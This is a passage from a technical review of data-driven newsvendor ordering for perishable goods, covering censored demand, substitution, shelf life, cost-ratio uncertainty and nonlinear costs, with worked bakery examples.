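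The choice between the two networks also matters much less than the missing margin. At a shortage cost of 10, choosing one network over the other changes the cost by 2%. The critical ratio at that shortage cost is 0.91, but the temporal CNN's orders covered only 63% of the units demanded, the highest share of any model. If demand were normally distributed, the right margin would save 59% compared with ordering the mean. These products sold only about 1.6 units a day, so demand was far from normal and the actual saving could be quite different, but it is unlikely to be as small as 2%.

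The study shows that the forecast with the lowest squared error does not always have the lowest cost when forecasts are used directly as orders. It did not vary the loss, so it provides no evidence about asymmetric losses. At a shortage cost of 5, the temporal CNN saved 18.7% compared with repeating yesterday's sales, and this saving must come from the forecasts, including their accidental upward bias. The researchers name quantile forecasts as a next step.

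### Small private data sets

Each of these studies uses its own data and benchmarks, so it is hard to say which method is best. *From Small to Large Data*, by de Graaf and three co-authors, examines this problem by reviewing five papers that each proposed a method and found it better than some alternative. The work was first presented in 2022 as *A meta analysis of data-driven newsvendor approaches*. Four of the five papers used proprietary data. Most did not share data or code, and the benchmarks differed from paper to paper, so the results were hard to repeat.

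Despite its title, the study is a new experiment and does not pool old results. It runs six methods on four data sets:

| Data | Products | Shops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 3 | 5 | 1,215 |
| Restaurant | 7 | 1 | 765 |
| Walmart, a subset | 10 | 10 | 1,942 |
| Store Item Demand, a public retail set | 50 | 10 | 1,826 |

For each product at each shop, the researchers used the first 75% of days for training and the rest for testing. They mainly used τ = 0.9 but also tried 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They chose each method's settings by its newsvendor cost in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. On the test days, they measured how much each method saved compared with using a single quantile of all past demand.

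Each of the six methods was best for at least one product at one shop, and which was best also depended on the cost ratio and the inputs. Some results contradicted the original papers. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues had reported that a linear model led to costs 53% higher on average than their neural network did, but in the new tests the linear model usually did better than more flexible ones.

The researchers also used cross-validation to choose a method separately for each product and shop. This often beat using one method for all of them. They tested the difference with the signed-rank test on savings averaged over the test period, which largely avoids the problem with using it on daily costs.

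On the bakery and restaurant data, the two sets with clearly perishable goods, one method did about as well as picking methods separately. It fits a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different sample of the data, and uses it to find past days that resemble tomorrow. The order is the τ-quantile of demand on those days, with more weight on the most similar ones. The forest is an ordinary regression forest, so the unequal costs affect only the choice of quantile. A method can therefore do very well on these goods without an asymmetric loss in the fitting step.

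That comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the directly fitted methods were linear models and neural networks, which differ from the forest in model as well as loss. None of the six methods was a symmetric forecast with a margin added.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because a single quantile of all past demand ignores the day of the week. In Huber's results at τ = 0.7, using a separate median for each weekday instead of one for all days cut the cost by 31%, with margins set in the same way. A method could therefore report a saving of about that size on similar data just by accounting for the day of the week.

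de Graaf and the co-authors published all four data sets and an open-source package with the methods. A forecaster can use the bakery data to run the missing comparison, with a squared-error model plus a margin and a weekday quantile alongside the direct fit. The test period is about 300 days, long enough to measure the share of days with all demand met to within 2.5 percentage points at τ = 0.75.

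## Sold-out shelves, longer shelf lives and uncertain costs

The newsvendor loss assumes that the shop knows past demand, throws away all leftovers at closing time, loses the sale when a product runs out, and can estimate the cost of a lost sale. Perishable retail often breaks these assumptions. The most common problem, and the one that harms a fitted model most, is that sales records miss any demand that remains after a product sells out.

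### What sold-out days do to the fit

A shop records sales, which are the smaller of demand and stock. If the shop sold out, demand that day is censored, meaning the shop knows only that demand was at least the quantity sold.

Suppose the shop in the running example has ordered 105 loaves every day. Demand is 105 or less on 60% of days. On the other 40% it is higher, but the shop can sell only 105. The share of days with sales of q or less is therefore below 0.6 for any q under 105 and is 1 at 105, so the 0.75-quantile of sales is 105. A model fitted to these sales under the pinball loss will recommend 105 again, and the shop will keep paying 27.9 a day instead of 25.4.

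Fit-then-correct does even worse. Sales have a mean of 94.3 loaves and a standard deviation of 13.4, so adding the usual margin gives an order of 103.3. The shop then sells out more often, which lowers recorded sales further. If it keeps refitting the model to its latest sales, the order drifts down to just under 100 loaves.

If the old order had been above 113.5, the 0.75-quantile of sales would have been correct, because censoring would have changed only values above 113.5. When orders vary from day to day, the quantile of sales can be too low even if some orders were ample.

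### Estimating the missing demand

A shop that records hourly sales can use the usual daily pattern to estimate the demand it missed after a product sold out, as Huber did. If a bakery sells its 80th and last loaf at 3 pm, and 80% of demand normally arrives by then, total demand was probably about 100 loaves. The estimate is less reliable when the product sells out early in the day.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from survival statistics, needs only daily sales and a record of which days sold out. Suppose a shop has ten days of data:

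| Stock | Sales on five days |
|---|---|
| 105 | 80, 90, 95, 105 (sold out), 105 (sold out) |
| 130 | 85, 100, 108, 118, 125 |

If sales are treated as demand, the 0.75-quantile is the eighth-lowest value, 108. Kaplan–Meier instead works upwards through the sales. Demand exceeded 100 on half of the ten days. Only three days provide information about demand above 105, and demand exceeded 108 on two of them, so the estimated chance of demand above 108 is 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33. Demand exceeded 118 on one of those two days, so the estimated chance of demand above 118 is 0.33 × 1/2 = 0.17. The estimate of F is therefore 0.67 at 108 and 0.83 at 118, so the shop should order 118, where the estimate first reaches 0.75.

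### A loss function for censored demand

Kaplan–Meier in this form ignores inputs such as the weekday. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (October 2026) handles them by changing the loss. If S is a past day's sales and Q is its stock, the loss for an order of q is

τ × max(S − q, 0) + (1 − τ) × max(q − S, 0) − (1 − τ) × max(q − Q, 0).

The first two terms are the pinball loss on sales. The third stops the loss from growing once q exceeds that day's stock, Q. On a sold-out day, S equals Q, so ordering more than Q adds no loss. On a day with leftovers, the loss from surplus stays constant above Q. Without that limit, days with leftovers would push high orders down, with no upward push from sold-out days to offset it.

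If past stock was independent of demand, the expected loss has slope

P(Q > q) × (F(q) − τ),

where P(Q > q) is the share of past days with stock above q. The pinball loss on true demand has slope F(q) − τ, so both losses fall up to the τ-quantile and rise after it, as long as some past orders were higher. In the ten-day example, the new loss is lowest at 118, the same order that Kaplan–Meier gives.

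The paper's proof needs three assumptions:

- Past orders are independent of demand once the model's inputs are taken into account. A manager who stocked up for a street festival that the data don't mention would violate this.
- For every combination of inputs, sales sometimes exceed the best order.
- The best order is unique.

The new loss is not convex, so fitting a linear model requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is harder than solving the original linear program. Neural networks can be trained on the new loss as usual.

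On simulated data, models fitted under this loss came steadily closer to the best orders as the sample grew from 128 to 2,048 observations. In the four simulations with a linear demand model, models that treated sales as demand did not improve, and some got worse. In the other three, which had nonlinear demand and less censoring, choosing a suitable model type mattered more when there was little data.

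The researchers also used Walmart sales data for 2,919 product-store series. The data do not include stock levels, so they simulated past orders that sold out on 20% or 40% of days. In ten of twelve settings, a neural network fitted to plain sales had costs 0.6% to 5.6% higher than one fitted under the censored loss. In the other two, its costs were about 1% and 5% lower. Linear models had lower costs under the censored loss in seven settings and higher costs in five.

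These gains are modest, but the test assumed that past orders had already met all demand as often as the target required. A shop that often runs out of stock has more to gain. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a fresh-retail data set that marks stockouts, could support a more realistic test.

### When past orders were never high enough

No loss function can recover demand that the shop never had the stock to observe. If every past order was 105 loaves, the censored loss falls as the order rises to 105 and is the same for every larger order. In *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) prove that no method can guarantee finding the best order, even with unlimited data, if demand falls below the largest past order on less than a share τ of days.

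For such cases, they derive the order that minimizes the worst possible regret. Let λ be the largest past order, p the probability that demand is below λ, and M a quantity that the seller is sure the best order does not exceed. The hedged order is

q = [(τ − p)M + (1 − τ)λ] / (1 − p).

With λ = 105, p = 0.6 and M = 140, the shop should order about 118 loaves, which would cost only 3% more than the best order. But the result depends heavily on M. With M = 160, the hedged order is about 126 loaves, which costs 16% more than the best order, while staying at 105 costs 10% more.

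Ordering high on a few days is often a better remedy. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* calculates the worst-case regret of Kaplan–Meier orders over all bounded demand distributions. When every past order was at the same low level, this regret stopped improving after a few tens of observations. With 50 observations, replacing one censored day with a day of ample stock cut it by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

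In the running example, ordering 140 loaves instead of 105 on five days would cost about 64 more. Switching to the best order afterwards would recover this in under a month, though five days will rarely be enough to find that order exactly. Days with ample stock are also useful for testing, because the shop can't measure the cost of a shortage on days when it sells out.

### Products that keep for several days

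If a product keeps until tomorrow, today's surplus can replace part of tomorrow's order. The overage cost c_o then depends on the stock already on the shelf and on demand over the following days, so it is no longer fixed for a single day.

Liao, Peng and Rong (2026), in *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge*, solve this by assigning each order all the costs it causes during its lifetime. They assume that the oldest units sell first, so units from a new order start to sell only when earlier stock has sold or expired, and later orders do not affect when they sell. Once demand is known, each order's cost can be calculated separately.

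Suppose a shop has 20 units left and receives a new delivery of q units that keep for three days. Demand over those days is 50, 40 and 45 units, and the next delivery arrives on the third morning. After the old stock sells, total demand for the new units is 30 by the end of the first day, 70 by the second and 115 by the third. Storing a unit overnight costs 1, an expired unit costs 10, and each unit of unmet demand costs 10 a day. Any shortage on the third day is attributed to the next order.

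| Order | Storage | Shortage | Expiry | Lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 130 |
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 130 | 175 | 0 | 150 | 325 |

The lifetime cost is a sum of newsvendor-type costs, each comparing the same q with demand up to a different day. It is convex, with a corner where q equals each of those demands, so a neural network can be trained on it just as on the newsvendor cost. If the product lasts one day, is delivered immediately and the shelf is empty when it arrives, the sum reduces to the newsvendor cost, with c_o equal to the storage cost plus the expiry cost.

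Liao and colleagues tested two types of network. One outputs the order directly. The other outputs a target for the stock on the delivery day, and a fixed calculation then subtracts the stock expected to remain by then. They also tried multiplying the second network's orders by a constant chosen on the training data. The benchmark was a two-step method that forecasts demand and delivery times and then balances the expected costs.

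The real data covered a beverage company's fresh beer and milk, with 853 combinations of product and distribution center but only 90 days of records. The scaled target-stock network had the lowest costs in most settings, and the two-step method usually beat the network that outputs orders directly. In four sets of simulations, the scaled network's costs were 5% to 7% lower than the two-step method's. But when shelf life was shortened from seven days to four, the two-step method beat all the networks on the real data.

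That exception matters for fresh food, which often keeps for only two or three days. The model also assumes that customers will wait for sold-out items, which suits a distributor better than a shop. Shoppers who pick the freshest carton leave older ones to expire, so a shop would waste more than the model predicts. A shop can still use the target-stock idea by forecasting how much it needs on the shelf and subtracting the leftovers it expects to be able to sell.

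### Customers who buy something else

When a bakery runs out of one roll, some customers buy another. The bakery then loses less than the full margin on the missing roll, while demand for the other rolls rises. If α_ji is the share of product j's disappointed customers who switch to product i, demand for product i becomes

D_i + Σ α_ji × max(D_j − q_j, 0),

where the sum runs over the other products. The best order for each product now depends on the orders for the rest, so a separate quantile for each product is no longer enough.

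Müller, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven inventory management under customer substitution*, studied six buns and six breads at nine shops of a large German bakery chain over 987 days. Products were sold out in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers could use hourly sales to estimate how many customers switched to another product. Depending on the product, 43% to 75% of customers would buy a substitute when their first choice was sold out. They also corrected the sales records by adding the missing demand for sold-out products and removing the extra sales of their substitutes.

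Their prices and switching rates show how much substitution can change the underage cost. The table assumes that the substitutes are in stock.

| Product | Margin per unit | Average margin from substitutes | Net loss per missing unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Bun 2 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Bread 4 | 1.10 | 1.34 | −0.24 |

For bun 2, which costs 0.06 to make, the critical ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.76. For bun 1 and bread 4, the bakery would earn more in the short run when the product is unavailable, because many customers switch to something more expensive, so the models set both order quantities to zero.

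Müller and colleagues trained a neural network directly on total profit, including substitution. It earned 97% of the profit possible with perfect foresight on buns and 88% on breads. A two-step method based on exponential smoothing earned 95% and 88%. With neural-network forecasts, the two-step method matched direct training on buns and beat it by one percentage point on breads. As in Huber's single-product tests, better forecasts explain the gain over exponential smoothing.

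Ignoring substitution lowered profit by about 14.5% for buns and 3.4% for breads with either method. The figure for buns is probably too high for a real bakery, because much of it comes from not stocking bun 1, which accounts for 64% of bun demand. The switching rates describe customers who occasionally find bun 1 sold out, and many of them might go elsewhere if the bakery never stocked it. Müller and colleagues warn against treating such results as advice to drop popular products. When they required the two-step method to meet at least 80% of demand for each bun, its profit fell from 97% to 86% of the maximum, which removed most of the gain from modeling substitution.

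### How much a wrong cost ratio matters

Lost goodwill is the hardest part of c_u to price. The table shows what happens in the running example when the shop fits its model at a τ other than 0.75.

| τ used | Cost ratio assumed | Order | Daily cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the mean) | 1 | 100.0 | 31.9 | 26% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 105.1 | 27.9 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 110.5 | 25.7 | 1% |
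| 0.75 | 3 | 113.5 | 25.4 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 116.8 | 25.8 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 125.6 | 29.4 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 132.9 | 34.6 | 36% |

Even halving the ratio is much better than ordering the mean. But a shop that greatly exaggerates the value of goodwill can do worse than one that ignores unequal costs.

If the shop is unsure about c_u, it should average the possible costs rather than the possible values of τ, because expected cost is linear in c_u and c_o. Suppose lost goodwill is equally likely to cost 0 or 6 per missing loaf. Then c_u is either 3 or 9, with an average of 6, and τ should be 6/7, or about 0.86. Averaging the two critical ratios, 0.75 and 0.90, would give 0.825, which is too low.

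Reversing the calculation gives the c_u implied by a service target. A manager who insists on meeting all demand on 90% of days is acting as if c_u were 9. Since the margin is only 3, the manager is valuing lost goodwill at 6 per missing loaf, one and a half times the loaf's price. That may be reasonable if customers who find no bread do all their shopping elsewhere.

Another option is to set a service target, calculate how much profit it costs, and let management decide whether the better service is worth it. Müller and colleagues recommend this because long-term shortage costs are hard to estimate. For breads, requiring the two-step method to meet 95% of demand for every product reduced profit from 89% to 82% of the maximum.

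A forecaster who expects the costs to change can fit several quantiles at once, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and choose between them later. If the supplier starts to take leftovers back at 0.50, as in the earlier example, the forecaster can interpolate between the 0.8- and 0.9-quantiles instead of refitting. The resulting order is within half a loaf of the best one.

Quantile crossing now matters because it could make the order fall when τ rises. The forecaster can sort each day's quantiles into increasing order, or use a smooth loss that makes crossing less common.

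### When the cost really is curved

Some costs grow faster than the size of the error. Ghosh, Sahare and Mukhoti (2020), in *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand*, study costs of the form

c_u × max(D − q, 0)^m + c_o × max(q − D, 0)^m,

where m = 1 is the ordinary newsvendor cost. For m above 1, c_u and c_o are no longer amounts of money per unit, so the seller can't calculate them from prices and margins.

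Their example is a chemotherapy drug. A shortage interrupts patients' treatment, and careless disposal of a surplus can harm the environment. These costs are severe, but a severe cost can still be linear. If each missing dose interrupts one patient's treatment, ten missing doses do ten times the harm, and a linear cost with a very high c_u is correct. The cost is curved if the harm from one missing dose depends on how many others are missing. For instance, a hospital may be able to borrow five doses from a neighboring hospital but not fifty.

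A seller can find the power m by comparing the costs of shortages of different sizes. If doubling the shortage doubles the cost, m is 1, and if it quadruples the cost, m is 2. When m is 2, squared error is the true cost of a shortage rather than a surrogate loss. The seller needs to check surpluses separately, because their cost may follow a different power.

The power can change the best order considerably, and the direction depends on demand. For uniform demand between 0 and b, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best order is

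b / (1 + (c_o/c_u)^(1/m)).

The table uses b = 1 with costs of 3 and 1 for uniform demand, and a mean of 1 with equal costs for exponential demand.

| Power m | Uniform demand | Exponential demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 3.34 |

When the cost grows as a high power of the error, the largest possible errors dominate it. If demand is uniform, the order moves to the middle of the demand range and the cost ratio hardly matters. The order keeps rising with the power if demand is exponential, because demand then has no upper limit and very busy days could cause very large shortages.

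Ghosh and Mukhoti (2022), in *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model*, estimate the order from past demand without assuming a distribution. They prove that if the best order is unique, the estimate approaches it as the data grow. Their method solves a polynomial equation that may have no usable solution for a given sample. Directly minimizing the average cost over past days is simpler. For m above 1, that average is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, between the lowest and highest past demand.
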